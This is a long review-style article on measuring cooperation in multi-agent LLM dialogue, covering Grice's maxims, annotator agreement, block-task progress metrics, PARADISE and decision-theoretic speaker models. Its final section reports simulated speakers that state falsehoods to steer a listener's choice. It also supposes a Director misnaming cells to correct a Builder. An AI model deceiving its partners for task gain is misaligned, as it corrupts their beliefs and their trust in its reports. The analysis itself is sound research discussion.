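# Measuring cooperation in multi-agent dialogue by its contribution to task progress

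## Cooperative talk under partial information, and how annotators score it

Cooperativity in dialogue is the degree to which a speaker's utterances serve the accepted purpose of the exchange. Linguists and computer scientists usually measure it by having people read and label transcripts. When the participants have a known goal, researchers can instead compute how much closer the task came to that goal after someone spoke. Both methods apply to human groups and to teams of large language models (LLMs, programs trained to produce text), whose members may each hold only part of the information a task requires.

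Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, created such a situation with large Lego blocks. Four people sit round a table. Three of them, the Directors, each have a tablet showing one side of a 3×3×3 target structure, but they do not know which side it is. The fourth, the Builder, has no picture but is the only one who may touch the blocks. The group talks and gestures until all three Directors agree that the building fits their views, but it succeeds only if the building matches the target. Nine of the ten recorded groups took about seven minutes and 190 utterances on average. The tenth talked for nearly 54 minutes, produced 1,399 utterances and got the structure wrong.

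*CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) turned the puzzle into a text-only simulator in which LLMs play all four roles. The board is a 3×3 grid, and each cell holds a stack of up to three blocks in any of five colours. A small block fills one cell and a large block fills two neighbouring cells. The Directors see the left, far and right walls of the target, and everyone sees the current board. On each turn, one to three Directors send a message, then the Builder places one block, removes one block or asks for clarification. A game lasts 20 turns.

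The three walls meet at two corners, so together they cover seven of the nine cells. Every stack along the walls is three blocks high, which makes 21 filled positions, and each Director sees nine of them. Two Directors can check each other only at a shared corner. Even there they may honestly disagree, because a large block that runs along the far wall looks large from the front and small to the Director who sees only its end. Information is partial in that no agent sees the whole goal and each holds facts that the others lack. Only the Builder can act, but it knows nothing about the target, and messages are its only link to the Directors. Nath and colleagues cite a stretch of the human recordings in which the group needed 23 turns of talk, over about 30 seconds, to settle a single action.

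### Grice's principle at the block table

VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, used the simulator to ask whether LLMs in this position talk cooperatively. They took their idea of cooperative talk from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that conversation is rational, purposeful behaviour. Participants expect one another to say what the conversation needs at that moment, given the purpose or direction they have all accepted. Grice called this the Cooperative Principle and sorted the more specific maxims under it into four groups: Quality, Quantity, Relation and Manner.

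Suppose the target has a large red block at the bottom of the left wall, and the board there is still empty. Quality requires speakers to try to tell the truth and to assert nothing without adequate evidence. A Director who calls the block orange violates it. Quantity requires as much information as the exchange needs and no more. "Put a red block on the left" omits the size and the cells, while a message that lists all nine positions on the wall makes it hard to find the one the Builder can use this turn. Relation requires relevance, so a Director whose wall is already complete violates it by demanding another change there. Manner requires clear, unambiguous, brief and orderly wording. "Put it next to the other one" is ambiguous if three blocks on the board could be the other one.

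Grice was unsure about the ban on saying too much. Surplus information might only waste time, though it can also mislead a hearer who looks for a point in it. *Grice's Cooperative Principle* (Davies, 2000) discusses a case where the surplus probably helps. People shown a white bird, a black bird and a white cup tend to say "the white cup", although there is only one cup, and the colour may let the listener find it faster. A Director who adds a landmark the Builder could have done without may be helping in the same way. Whether the extra words are padding depends on what they do for the Builder, which a word count cannot show. Grice also admitted that he had framed the maxims too narrowly, as if people talked only to exchange information, and wanted them widened to cover talk that directs what others do, as in the block task.

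Cooperating in talk is different from sharing a goal. In Grice's example, two people mend a car together, though each may plan to drive off in it and leave the other stranded. Their ultimate aims conflict, but the Cooperative Principle requires only a common immediate aim. The conflict is greater in court, where the two sides want opposite verdicts. Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026), in *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, collected 3,325 question-and-answer pairs from cross-examinations in three American trials. They argue that a skilled witness may well follow the maxims, because a witness who seems cooperative is more credible. In the block task, by contrast, all four agents want the same structure but can still communicate badly, so a poor instruction is not evidence of ill will.

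Cooperative talk need not be polite. Grice placed "Be polite" outside his conversational maxims, among the aesthetic, social or moral maxims that speakers also observe. Davies describes a real exchange at a university party, where someone asked a newly hired poet what sort of poetry they wrote and got the aggressive reply "Name me six poets." The reply is rude and unhelpful, but Grice's account can still explain what it conveys, which is that the question is not worth answering because the person asking knows nothing about poetry. Davies uses the phrase "cooperation drift" for the slide from Grice's technical sense of cooperation to the everyday sense of being nice and helpful. A Director who snaps "No, red, bottom layer, left corner" has served the task, unlike one who writes "Great work, team, nearly there!" Nath and colleagues assign each Director in the simulator a personality to keep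 the messages from sounding alike, so a rater who rewards warmth would partly be scoring the personality.

Grice distinguished flouting a maxim from other ways of failing to fulfil it. A speaker may violate a maxim quietly, and so perhaps mislead. A speaker may also opt out ("my lips are sealed") or face a clash between two maxims. The Director who sees only the end of a large block faces a clash, because giving the block's full size, as Quantity requires, would mean stating a size without evidence, which Quality forbids. To flout a maxim is to fail it openly so that the hearer will look for another meaning. If the target calls for a red block and a Director says "Lovely, another blue one", the Builder is supposed to notice the irony and take the block away. VanderHoeven and colleagues instead use "flouting" for accidental rule-breaking and the omission of important information, and they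 attribute no intent to the models. "Breach", meaning any failure to meet a maxim, intended or not, is a better word for this.

### What annotators do

To score talk by annotation, researchers first write a coding scheme, a list of labels with instructions for applying them. They train two or more raters on it, have them label the same material independently, and compute how well the labels agree. Raw percentage agreement flatters the raters, because two people who both use one label nearly all the time will agree often without looking closely at anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

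κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two raters mark 100 Director messages as relevant or irrelevant and agree on 82 of them. One rater called 60 messages relevant and the other 50. By chance, they would both say "relevant" on 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 of the messages and both say "irrelevant" on 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. If each rater had instead called 90 messages relevant and they still agreed on 82, chance agreement would be 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 and kappa would be 0.

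In *Measuring Non-cooperation in Dialogue*, Plüss and Piwek (2016) used the method with unusual care. Their annotators labelled six excerpts from political interviews, 88 turns in all. Earlier coders of task dialogue had marked cooperative behaviour directly, but Plüss and Piwek wanted neutral labels, so their annotators never had to say whether anyone was cooperating.

Four annotators divided each turn into segments and labelled each segment as giving information, requesting it, responding with it, accepting or rejecting. Seven annotators then judged whether statements were on topic, objective, accurate and new, whether questions were neutral and reasonable, and whether replies were relevant and complete. A program compared the labels with a set of rules for political interviews, which Plüss and Piwek had drawn from the linguistics literature. The rules specify which actions each role may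 perform and which obligations each action creates. For instance, a fair new question obliges the politician to take it up and then answer it in full. Each permitted action or met obligation counts as a cooperative feature, and each forbidden action or unmet obligation counts as a non-cooperative one. The degree of cooperation is the share of a speaker's features that are cooperative, so a politician with 12 cooperative features and 4 non-cooperative ones scores 12/16, or 0.75.

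Agreement on what the segments did was fair, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.657. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement on content was lower, at 0.454. The table gives the figures for each kind of reply. The maxims in it are a rough pairing and are not part of Plüss and Piwek's scheme.

| Judgement about a reply | Nearest maxim | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
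| New or repeated | Quantity (no more than needed) | 0.917 | 0.762 |
| Relevant or irrelevant | Relation | 0.772 | 0.411 |
| Complete or incomplete | Quantity (enough) | 0.691 | 0.385 |
| Accurate or inaccurate | Quality | 0.968 | −0.014 |

Annotators agreed best on whether a reply repeated something, which anyone can check against the transcript. They almost always agreed on accuracy, but no more than would be expected by chance. This is probably partly because, under the instructions, annotators had to be charitable and choose "accurate" when they had no evidence either way. The label for whether a statement was on topic has the same weakness, with raw agreement of 0.900, chance agreement of 0.891 and a kappa of 0.083.

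Plüss and Piwek then compared their scores with ratings from 54 survey respondents, who had judged how correctly each speaker behaved. The correlation was 0.753 for interviewers and 0.271 for politicians. With six speakers in each role, neither figure is statistically significant (p = 0.084 and p = 0.603). In all six interviews, the scores ranked the two speakers in the same order as the respondents did, which has a 1 in 64 probability of happening by chance. This is encouraging for ranking two speakers within a conversation, but it offers little support for the score values themselves.

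Researchers increasingly use an LLM as the rater, giving it a transcript and a list of questions and turning its answers into a score. Nath and colleagues did this for the block task because, they write, human evaluation was "not feasible" at their scale. They had 18,000 turns, from 15 models acting as Directors on 20 structures, with three runs each and 20 turns per game. They used three LLM judges. The first checks whether each Director's private reasoning picks out the right missing block. The second assesses the public message on criteria such as whether it adds anything new. The third assesses whether a sensible Builder could have found a correct move from all the messages in a turn. Each "yes" scores 1, each "no" 0 and each "unclear" 0.5, and they average three runs of every judge. Averaging evens out random variation between runs but doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every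 time.

Zheng and colleagues describe a mistake that could be of this kind. A flight attendant, asked in court whether she had falsified an incident report, answered that a colleague had once corrected one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, classed the answer as non-cooperative because it broke the maxims, without accounting for whether the two speakers had different goals. It also classed the answer as harmful to her case, although the evasion had helped it. This is one example from an old model, and larger models in the same study tended to match human judgement more closely.

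### The case for measuring progress instead

The argument for a progress measure starts from four complaints about judges, each of which holds only under certain conditions: judges disagree, reward fluent talk, cannot see private information, and cost too much.

Raters disagree on some questions but not others. Plüss and Piwek's agreement score of 0.454 is poor, but Zhu and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.971 for annotators of the block task who recorded which relations between blocks each utterance expressed. So people agree very well about what a Director said, but less well about whether it was relevant or sufficient. This disagreement is a reason to measure progress instead only if it would persist under a better coding scheme and the record of progress is more reliable than the ratings. In the simulator the record is more reliable, since the program logs every block. With human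 groups, the record again depends on people. Annotators who reconstructed the buildings from video reached an average kappa of 0.893 but only 0.587 for one group, because they had entered the same blocks at different coordinates.

The complaint about fluency has the weakest support. *Aspects of Dynamics in Dialogue Collaboration* (2023) comes closest to testing it. Two of its authors watched 23 recorded dialogues, in which pairs of players tried to guess popular answers to survey questions, and rated on a five-point scale how much the players collaborated. Their agreement was decent, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement for numerical ratings) of 0.696. Ratings were lower when one player did most of the talking and when the second player was slow to come in. Those are surface features, and the raters also reported relying on nods, eye contact and posture. However, balance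 is different from fluency, and a balanced conversation may be more collaborative. A proper test would show raters the same instruction in polished and in clumsy wording, with the same block and cell named in both, and compare the scores. Even then, some difference would be fair, because the maxim of Manner requires clear wording.

The point about private information is strong for political interviews, where an annotator often cannot know whether a politician's claim is accurate. It is much weaker for the block task, because the simulator stores every Director's view and a researcher could give all three to the judge. A progress measure also relies on knowledge that no player has, since computing the distance to the finished structure requires knowing that structure. A fair comparison would give the judge the same knowledge. If the judge still missed what a progress score detects, the complaint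 would be justified.

Human raters are expensive, and LLM judges much less so. Zhu and colleagues' corpus contains just under two hours of video, and two people annotated each of speech, gesture and structure. Doing the same for 18,000 turns would be impractical. A progress score costs almost nothing to compute once the simulator exists, but it needs a goal that a program can check. A political interview has no finished structure to compare with, and for most conversations defining one would cost far more than hiring a rater.

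The four complaints, if they hold, are reasons to replace the judge, but they are not evidence that progress is the right replacement. VanderHoeven and colleagues claim that agents are appropriately Gricean "when their utterances contribute toward shared task progress." This claim is attractive because Grice defined cooperative talk by its purpose, and the purpose of the block task is the finished structure. But progress also depends on the Builder, who may put a block on the wrong layer after a flawless instruction, or guess the right colour after the Director names the wrong one. *Aspects of Dynamics in Dialogue Collaboration* makes the general objection that people can collaborate extensively without succeeding at their task. Progress can therefore measure cooperativity only under certain conditions.

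## Task progress as a measured quantity

Task progress is the reduction in a computed distance between the current state of a task and its goal. If d(t) is the distance after turn t, the progress made on that turn is d(t − 1) − d(t). This is positive if the group moved closer to the goal and negative if it moved away. To compute it, a researcher needs a record of the state after every turn, a description of the goal and a rule for comparing the two.

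Success, by contrast, is a yes-or-no measure of whether the group completed the task. A group that starts with an empty board and stops one block short has failed, even though it built nearly the whole structure. VanderHoeven and colleagues began some games with part of the structure in place, so they report changes from the start as well as final scores. In the 200 games they ran to collect training data, groups that started with an empty board gained 28 percentage points of completion on average, while groups that started with two correct layers lost 5. The second set of groups still ended with more of the structure standing, but only because of the layers the researchers had placed at the start.

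Speed is progress divided by turns or time, and effort is what the agents use, such as words, messages or computation. Measures of progress and speed can rank the same teams differently. In *COOP²*, Yang, Nourzad and colleagues (2026) put teams of LLM agents into MA-Crafter, a simulated world where they gather resources and make tools for points until time runs out. Teams of six agents running on the open-weight model Llama-4-Scout averaged 32.6 points when they did not communicate and 19.8 when they spoke in a fixed order before acting. Yet the talking teams earned 1.24 points per step of the simulated world, about twice the silent teams' 0.61. They completed only 14 steps, against the silent teams' 53, because discussion and waiting used up so much of the time limit. These figures are rough because they average only five runs, but the ranking clearly depends on whether points are counted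 in total or per step.

### The block task's formulas

The block simulator compares the board with the target after each successful move. Two blocks match only if they have the same colour and size. VanderHoeven and colleagues give these formulas:

- **Completion percentage (CP)** = target positions that hold exactly the right block / all target positions. A position is one layer of one cell.
- **Intersection over union (IoU)** = Σ|A ∩ B| / Σ|A ∪ B|, summed over the nine cells. A is the set of blocks in a cell on the board, and B is the set in the same cell of the target. The order of the blocks does not matter.
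- **Position accuracy (PA)** = cells in which A and B are identical / 9.
- **Overall progress (OP)** = (CP + IoU + PA) / 3.
- **Change per turn** = OP(t) − OP(t − 1).

Overall progress (OP) ranges from 0 to 1. The distance to the goal is 1 − OP, and the progress made on a turn is the change in OP over that turn.

Suppose one column should hold small red, green and blue blocks, from bottom to top, but has a yellow block in place of the green one. The Builder can lift only the top block, so the repair takes at least four moves. In the table, this column is the whole structure.

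| Move | Column, bottom to top | CP | IoU | PA | OP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | red, yellow, blue | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.39 | |
| Remove blue | red, yellow | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| Remove yellow | red | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.22 | +0.03 |
| Place green | red, green | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.44 | +0.22 |
| Place blue | red, green, blue | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.56 |

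The instruction "Take the blue block off" scores −0.19, even though it is the only one the Director can give to start the repair. The last instruction scores +0.56, mostly because position accuracy rises from 0 to 1 when the column is complete. On a full board of 21 blocks, with every other column finished, the first move would still lower overall progress, but only by about 0.03.

### Choosing a metric and a time horizon

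Using one of the three components alone does not help, since none of them rises when the blue block comes off. A count of the moves still needed would work better. If a column has h blocks, the lowest k of them are correct, and the target column has H blocks, then correcting it takes (h − k) + (H − k) moves. In the example this count falls from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and 0, so each correct instruction gets the same credit. Large blocks complicate the count, because one move fills two cells and a wrong block can trap others beneath both.

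The two kinds of distance can give very different results. A column with blue at the bottom, green in the middle and red on top has the right blocks in the wrong order. It scores 0.78 on overall progress, although the Builder needs six moves to take it apart and rebuild it. A column with only the red block in place scores 0.22 and is two moves from completion.

Completion percentage and overall progress also treat wrong blocks differently. If the Builder puts a yellow block on top of a lone red one, completion does not change, because the green block is still missing. Intersection over union falls, because the column now contains a block that the target does not. In the training-data games that began with the left wall complete, completion rose by 4.3 percentage points on average while overall progress did not change.

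VanderHoeven and colleagues report a sharper conflict in 40 games with GPT-4o-mini as the Builder, where overall progress fell by 0.061 on average while completion rose by 2.1 points. This result looks suspect because one game lost 0.630 of overall progress although completion did not fall in any of them, and it is hard to see how the formulas could produce that from a starting board that contained only correct blocks. The figures from Nath and colleagues contain a smaller discrepancy, in that the published overall progress for 14 of their 15 Director models is 0.03 to 0.05 below the mean of the three published components. This should not happen if all the averages cover the same games. Completion percentage is the safer figure to compare across studies, even though wrong blocks in unfilled positions do not affect it.

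The simulator also judges steps by whether they are oracle moves, which are legal moves that its program lists as leading towards the target. Nath and colleagues include the removal of a correct block when a wrong one lies beneath it, so removing the blue block is an oracle move even though it reduces overall progress. However, as they describe the rules, the program checks for buried mistakes only in columns that are as tall as the target. Once the blue block is off, the column is too short, and the rule for short columns is to add whatever block the target has at the next layer, which is blue. If the code follows this description, it lists putting the blue block back as an oracle move and does not list removing the yellow one. Nath and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle does not look ahead. Such cases are a minority, since 95.4% of oracle moves were placements, but the share of turns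 that needed a removal grew sharply after turn 10 as mistakes accumulated.

The result also depends on how long the researcher waits before scoring an instruction. Compared with the start of the four-move repair, overall progress is 0.19 lower after one move, 0.17 lower after two, 0.06 higher after three and 0.61 higher after four. If the wrong block were at the bottom, the repair would take six moves, and progress would stay below its starting value until the fifth.

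Adding up the changes over a whole game avoids this, because the sum is the final score minus the starting score. However, the sum does not show which turns helped, and the turn limit distorts it. A team that begins the four-move repair with two turns left will finish with a lower score than if it had left the mistake alone.

VanderHoeven and colleagues' simulator partly allows for temporary losses. It averages the last three changes and classifies a game as improving if the average is above −0.05. The 0.03 dip on a full board passes this test, but so does a steady loss of 0.04 per turn, which would add up to 0.4 over ten turns.

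The choice of horizon can also affect how agents play. VanderHoeven and colleagues gave some Builders a tool that estimates how far each Director's instruction would advance the structure. The Builder then carries out the instruction with the highest estimate. If the estimate covers only one move, the Builder will pass over a necessary removal whenever another Director proposes a correct placement. The researchers grade individual turns with a separate score from 0 to 6.

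### What other measures need to know

The HCRC Map Task of 1991 provided an early continuous measure of task progress. One person described a route to a partner whose map did not show it, and the researchers scored the pair by route deviation, the area between the original route and the one the partner drew. *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) adapts the task for two LLM agents. One sees a 5×5 grid with obstacles and a destination, and the other moves without seeing the map. A conversation succeeds if the second agent reaches the destination within 30 turns. MultiAgentBench, a 2025 benchmark for teams of LLM agents, measures progress by milestones, which are intermediate results on the way to the goal. Yang and colleagues check whether agents meet the requirements for acting together, such as standing in the right places.

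| Measure | What it needs to know about the goal | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress in the block task | Every block in the finished structure | Yes, after every move |
| Route deviation in the Map Task | The whole intended route | Yes, once the drawing is finished |
| Success within 30 turns (Hernandez and Wilson) | A test for the finished state | None |
| Milestones in MultiAgentBench | A list of intermediate results and a way to recognise each | Yes, at each milestone |
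| Cooperative requirements (Yang and colleagues) | What each small task demands of the agents | None in the main score, but a degree of satisfaction for each attempt |

A measure that uses more detail about the goal is not always better. Route deviation treats the original route as the only good one, so a partner who reaches the destination by a sensible detour scores worse than one who stays close to the route but stops a little early. Hernandez and Wilson's version accepts any route, which is fairer if the purpose is to arrive, but in 1991 the purpose was to reproduce a particular path, so a detour was an error.

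A yes-or-no score does not distinguish near misses from complete failures. Hernandez and Wilson ran 100 conversations between GPT-4o agents on each of four tasks. In one task, a pair had to reproduce a sequence of four abstract symbols, and 34% succeeded. A pair with three symbols right counts the same as a pair with none. In the map task, where 55% succeeded, an agent one square from the destination counts the same as one that never left the start. The program already searches each map for a clear path before the game, and the same search could have given the number of squares still to go. Hernandez and Wilson also record how many turns the successful conversations took. This is a reasonable measure of speed for pairs that succeed, but it can make a model look fast when it fails all the difficult maps and finishes only the easy ones.

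Milestones fall between these extremes. For the faulty column, a researcher might choose "yellow block gone", "green block in place" and "column complete". The first correct instruction would then score 0 instead of −0.19, and each of the next three would score a third. This is an improvement, but only if the researcher foresaw the repair. If a team keeps credit for the milestones it has reached, the score also cannot fall when the team undoes its own work. When a program cannot recognise a milestone, such as "the team has agreed on a plan", a person or an LLM has to judge whether the team has reached it, and the progress score was meant to replace that kind of judgement.

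Yang and colleagues do not need a picture of a finished world. They divide the game into small tasks and write the requirements of each into the program. Enough agents must have the right tools, stand close enough and act at the same time, and some tasks have others as prerequisites. The main score counts only completed tasks, with more points for those that have more or harder requirements. Partial credit appears in a separate figure. Whenever agents attempt a task, the program computes how far they fell short on each kind of requirement:

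shortfall = 1 − min(s, 1)

Here s is how fully the agents met the requirement, and the program averages the shortfall over all attempts. If a block needs four agents to push it and three are in position, s is presumably 3/4 and the shortfall 1/4.

A team can have a low shortfall and still make little progress. Six GPT-5.4 agents that spoke in a fixed order had an average shortfall of 0.25 on position and none on prerequisites. Without communication, the same model had shortfalls of 0.47 and 0.17. Yet the silent teams scored 691.4 points, while the talking teams scored 34.6. The talking teams completed less than a third as many steps, and because the shortfall is an average over attempts, it does not penalize a team for attempting little. The shortfall is useful for finding out why joint actions fail, but it is a poor substitute for measuring distance to a goal.

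### PARADISE and the return of human judgement

Long before LLMs, designers of spoken dialogue systems had to weigh success against the time and effort a dialogue took. In one comparison of two train enquiry systems, Agent A stopped to confirm each detail with the caller, while Agent B included the confirmation in its next question. Agent A succeeded more often, but its dialogues were about twice as long, and the researchers could not say which difference mattered more. In *PARADISE*, Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997) proposed a way to weigh the two differences against each other.

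Walker and colleagues represent a task as a set of attributes with correct values. For one caller these might be departure from Torino, arrival in Milano, travel in the evening and a train at 8 pm. They measure success by how well these values match the ones the caller and the system have exchanged by the end of the dialogue. A dialogue that gets three of the four values right receives partial credit. To correct for chance matches, they use kappa, treating the dialogues as one annotator and the answer key as the other.

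Walker and colleagues illustrate the measure with invented figures for 100 dialogues with each agent. Agent A gets 79.5% of the values right and Agent B 59%. With an expected chance agreement of 0.079, kappa is 0.777 for Agent A and 0.555 for Agent B. They point out that pooling all the attributes raises these figures, because a random guess is less likely to be right among 14 possible values than among the two or four for a single attribute. Computing kappa for each attribute and averaging the results gives 0.70 for Agent A.

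Costs are whatever the designers want less of, such as utterances, elapsed time or repairs. In the two sample dialogues, Agent A's takes 23 utterances and Agent B's takes 10. Misunderstandings that the speakers clear up before the end do not reduce success, but they do add to the costs. The overall score is:

performance = α × success − (w₁ × cost₁ + w₂ × cost₂ + …)

Researchers must first put the measures on a common scale, because kappa and a count of utterances have different units. They then ask users to rate their satisfaction and run a linear regression to find the weights, α and w, that best predict these ratings from success and costs.

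The weights can decide which agent scores higher. Suppose that, on the common scale, Agent A is at +1 for both success and length and Agent B is at −1 for both. With weights of α = 0.5 for success and w = 0.3 for length, Agent A scores 0.2 and Agent B −0.2. Swapping the two weights also swaps the scores. Users' ratings determine the right weights, because nothing in the task record can, so the measure depends on human judgement even though it is built from objective counts.

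This is not necessarily a defect, since a railway company presumably wants callers to be satisfied, and the review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) describes satisfaction as a powerful metric that other methods often overlook. But errors in the ratings carry over into the weights. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that users interpret the same question differently and that, in laboratory studies, they tend to forget their goal and so misjudge whether they achieved it. A caller who has forgotten the assigned destination may be pleased with a ticket to the wrong city, and a regression on such ratings would give success too little weight. The survey also cites a comparison in which expert and user ratings correlated at 0.66, which is strong but leaves room for the two groups to produce different weights.

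Measures without raters also depend on human judgement, because someone has to choose the weights. Overall progress gives each component a third of the score, and no experiment determined those weights. Yang and colleagues decide how many points a difficult task is worth. These choices are at least easy to inspect, and the program applies them in the same way to every game.

### Tasks without a computable distance

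For some tasks, a program can check whether the goal has been reached but can't usefully measure how close it is. A four-digit combination lock stays shut whether three digits are right or none are. Similarly, every test of a piece of software may fail until the last of several faults is fixed. For such tasks, researchers may only be able to test for success, unless they can inspect the problem directly and count the correct digits or remaining faults.

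In other tasks, the important state is what the participants believe. When doctors discuss a diagnosis, a good remark may change a colleague's mind long before anyone orders a test or writes a prescription. A researcher could stop the discussion at intervals and ask each doctor how likely they think each disease is, but this would interrupt the conversation and still require someone to know the right answer. The block task has a mild form of this problem, because a clarifying question doesn't change the board and so scores zero on the turn when the Builder asks it.

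A third difficulty is that many goals do not exist until the participants have talked. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Talk and Thought*, studied nine collections of problem-solving dialogues, including conversations in which people plan travel, fitness or studies with an AI assistant. They treat goal setting as one of seven processes within the dialogue, and found that groups skip, return to and repeat these processes. If a traveller asks for a week in Rome, learns what it would cost and happily settles on four days in Naples, the conversation has moved away from the original request, but measuring it against the final plan would make it a success by definition. A researcher could ask the traveller afterwards what they had really wanted from the trip and compute a distance to that, but the measure would then depend on the traveller's own judgement.

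## From Grice's maxims to utterances a partner can act on

A progress score can stand in for a judgement of cooperativity only if cooperative utterances are also the useful ones. There are two main arguments that they are. The first is that when agents are given only a shared reward for finishing a task, their messages come to follow some of Grice's maxims. The second is that the maxims can be derived from what a partner needs in order to act on an utterance.

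### From a shared reward to the maxims

Vogel, Bodoia and colleagues (2013), in *Emergence of Gricean Maxims from Multi-Agent Decision Theory*, adapted their task from the Cards corpus, 1,266 transcripts of an online game. Two people explore a maze with playing cards scattered through it and chat by text until they have collected six consecutive cards of one suit. The artificial agents in the paper play a simpler version, in which both must reach the square that holds the ace of spades. Each agent knows its own position but not its partner's, and sees the card only when standing on its square.

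The agents choose their actions with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. The model specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions and their effects, the observations each state can produce, and the reward. The agent cannot see the true state, so it keeps a probability for every possible state and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation. A policy specifies what to do for any set of probabilities, and the best policy has the highest expected reward over time. In the card game, reaching the goal earns a large reward and every other action carries a small penalty, so the agents get a higher total reward by reaching the goal in fewer actions.

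The board has 231 squares. Two players and a card can occupy them in more than 12 million ways, which was too many for the planning algorithms, so Vogel and colleagues grouped the squares into 16 regions that human players had described in similar words. An agent starts by giving each region a 1 in 16 chance of holding the card. If it searches one region and finds nothing, that region's probability drops to zero and each of the other 15 rises to 1 in 15. The agent treats a message as another observation. The researchers worked out what "top" meant by counting where players in the transcripts stood when they described their own position that way. An agent that hears "top" assigns more probability to those regions.

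With two agents, the model becomes a decentralised POMDP, in which each agent acts on its own observations but both share a reward. To act perfectly, an agent would have to consider everything its partner might have seen and done, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. Vogel and colleagues therefore simplified the problem. Their speaking agent, DialogBot, assumes that its partner does not reason about DialogBot's beliefs. It keeps one averaged estimate of what the partner believes, and it predicts the partner's moves as if the partner were certain where everything was. DialogBot can say "top", "bottom", "left", "right" or "middle". Their other agent, ListenerBot, understands messages but cannot send any, and it has no model of its partner.

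Each pairing played from 500 random starting positions with a limit of 50 moves. Two ListenerBots succeeded 84.4% of the time and took 19.8 moves on average, compared with 87.2% and 17.5 moves for a mixed pair and 90.6% and 16.6 moves for two DialogBots. The mixed pair improved the success rate only about half as much as two DialogBots did, because ListenerBot found the card first in roughly half the games and had no way to report it.

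Nobody programmed DialogBot to be truthful or relevant, but in most games it found the card and reported where it was. Some early policies, produced before the planning algorithm had finished improving them, lied about the card's location or did not report it. These policies received less reward because the partner went to the wrong place or kept searching, and better ones replaced them. When the card was in the bottom left corner, DialogBot alternated between "left" and "bottom" to describe a location it had no single word for. Vogel and colleagues conclude that Quality, Relation and the first half of Quantity (say enough) emerge from the shared reward. They did not test Manner or the second half of Quantity (say no more than enough), since an agent with five one-word messages has little room to be wordy or obscure.

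The success rates are weaker evidence for the maxims than they look. ListenerBot cannot speak at all, so the difference of 31 games in 500 shows only that talking helped. To show that truthful and relevant talk was what helped, the experiment would have needed another agent that could speak but ignored its partner's beliefs. The change in the policies during planning is better evidence, although the researchers describe it without counting true and false reports. DialogBot also started with some advantages, since its words already meant what human players had meant by them and it expected its partner to believe them.

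In a follow-up paper, *Implicatures and Nested Beliefs in Approximate Decentralized-POMDPs*, Vogel, Potts and Jurafsky (2013) found that agents of this kind also come to infer unstated meanings from each other's messages, again as a by-product of maximising the shared reward.

### When a false message pays

The rational speech act model (RSA) does something similar for single utterances. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) explains it with three faces, one with a hat and glasses, one with only glasses and one with neither. A speaker wants to identify one of them as a friend and can say only "my friend has glasses" or "my friend has a hat". A literal listener who hears "glasses" gives each of the two faces with glasses a probability of 1/2. If the friend has both, "hat" is more informative because it fits only one face. If speakers choose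 each utterance in proportion to the probability a literal listener would then give the correct face, this speaker says "hat" two-thirds of the time. A listener who reasons about speakers in this way and hears "glasses" assigns a probability of 3/4 to the face with only glasses.

The speaker's utility in this model is:

utility = ln P(intended meaning | utterance) − cost of the utterance

*The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) matches the parts of the model to Grice's maxims. The literal listener rules out false utterances, as Quality does. The first term of the speaker's utility rewards informativeness, which covers Quantity and to some extent Relation, and the cost term favours short utterances, which is part of Manner. Goodman and Frank go further and treat this one utility as a replacement for the maxims. Nath and colleagues describe their Directors in related terms, with the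 probability of sending a message proportional to the base model's probability of producing it times how well an imagined listener could recover the intended meaning from it.

In *Pragmatics in Language Grounding*, Fried, Tomlin and colleagues (2022) prefer such models to programming the maxims directly, which proved difficult because Grice's maxims are vague and overlap. They also note that RSA speakers choose from a fixed list of utterances and that most applications cover a single turn. A Director, by contrast, writes freely and has 20 turns.

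A more basic problem for a progress score is that RSA usually rewards a speaker for giving the listener accurate beliefs, while progress depends on what the listener does. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) simulates a game in which improving the listener's beliefs and improving its actions can call for different messages. The game has nine objects, and each colour and shape adds or subtracts points. The listener picks one of three objects on offer. The speaker knows all the values and can send one message giving the value of one colour or shape.

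A speaker that aimed at accurate beliefs always told the truth, and its listener earned 0.54 points on average. A speaker that tried to get the best object chosen told the truth only 33% of the time, and its listener earned 1.18. For example, it might claim that circles were worth 2 points when they were worth 1, because that made the listener more likely to take the circle. A speaker that maximised the listener's expected points, an aim close to what decision theorists call the value of information, was truthful 36% of the time, and its listener earned 1.28. However, the false beliefs led to worse choices among other objects. Over all possible choices of three objects, the listeners of the two less truthful speakers averaged 0.49 and 0.52 points, slightly less than the listener who had heard only the truth.

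When the speakers planned for all nine objects at once, the share of true messages rose to 44% for the speaker that promoted the best object and 53% for the one that maximised expected points. When the second speaker always sent its best message, instead of choosing with some randomness, all its messages were true.

Sumers and colleagues also ran a game with one right answer and no points for anything else, in which all speakers were fully truthful. The search for the ace of spades is much closer to that game, since there is one card and a false report of its position only misleads the partner. So DialogBot's truthfulness is probably partly due to the choice of task. The block task leaves more room for useful falsehoods. For example, if the Builder always places blocks one cell too far to the right, a Director who notices this can get a block into the right place by naming the cell to the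 left of the correct one, but the Builder then has a false belief about the target.

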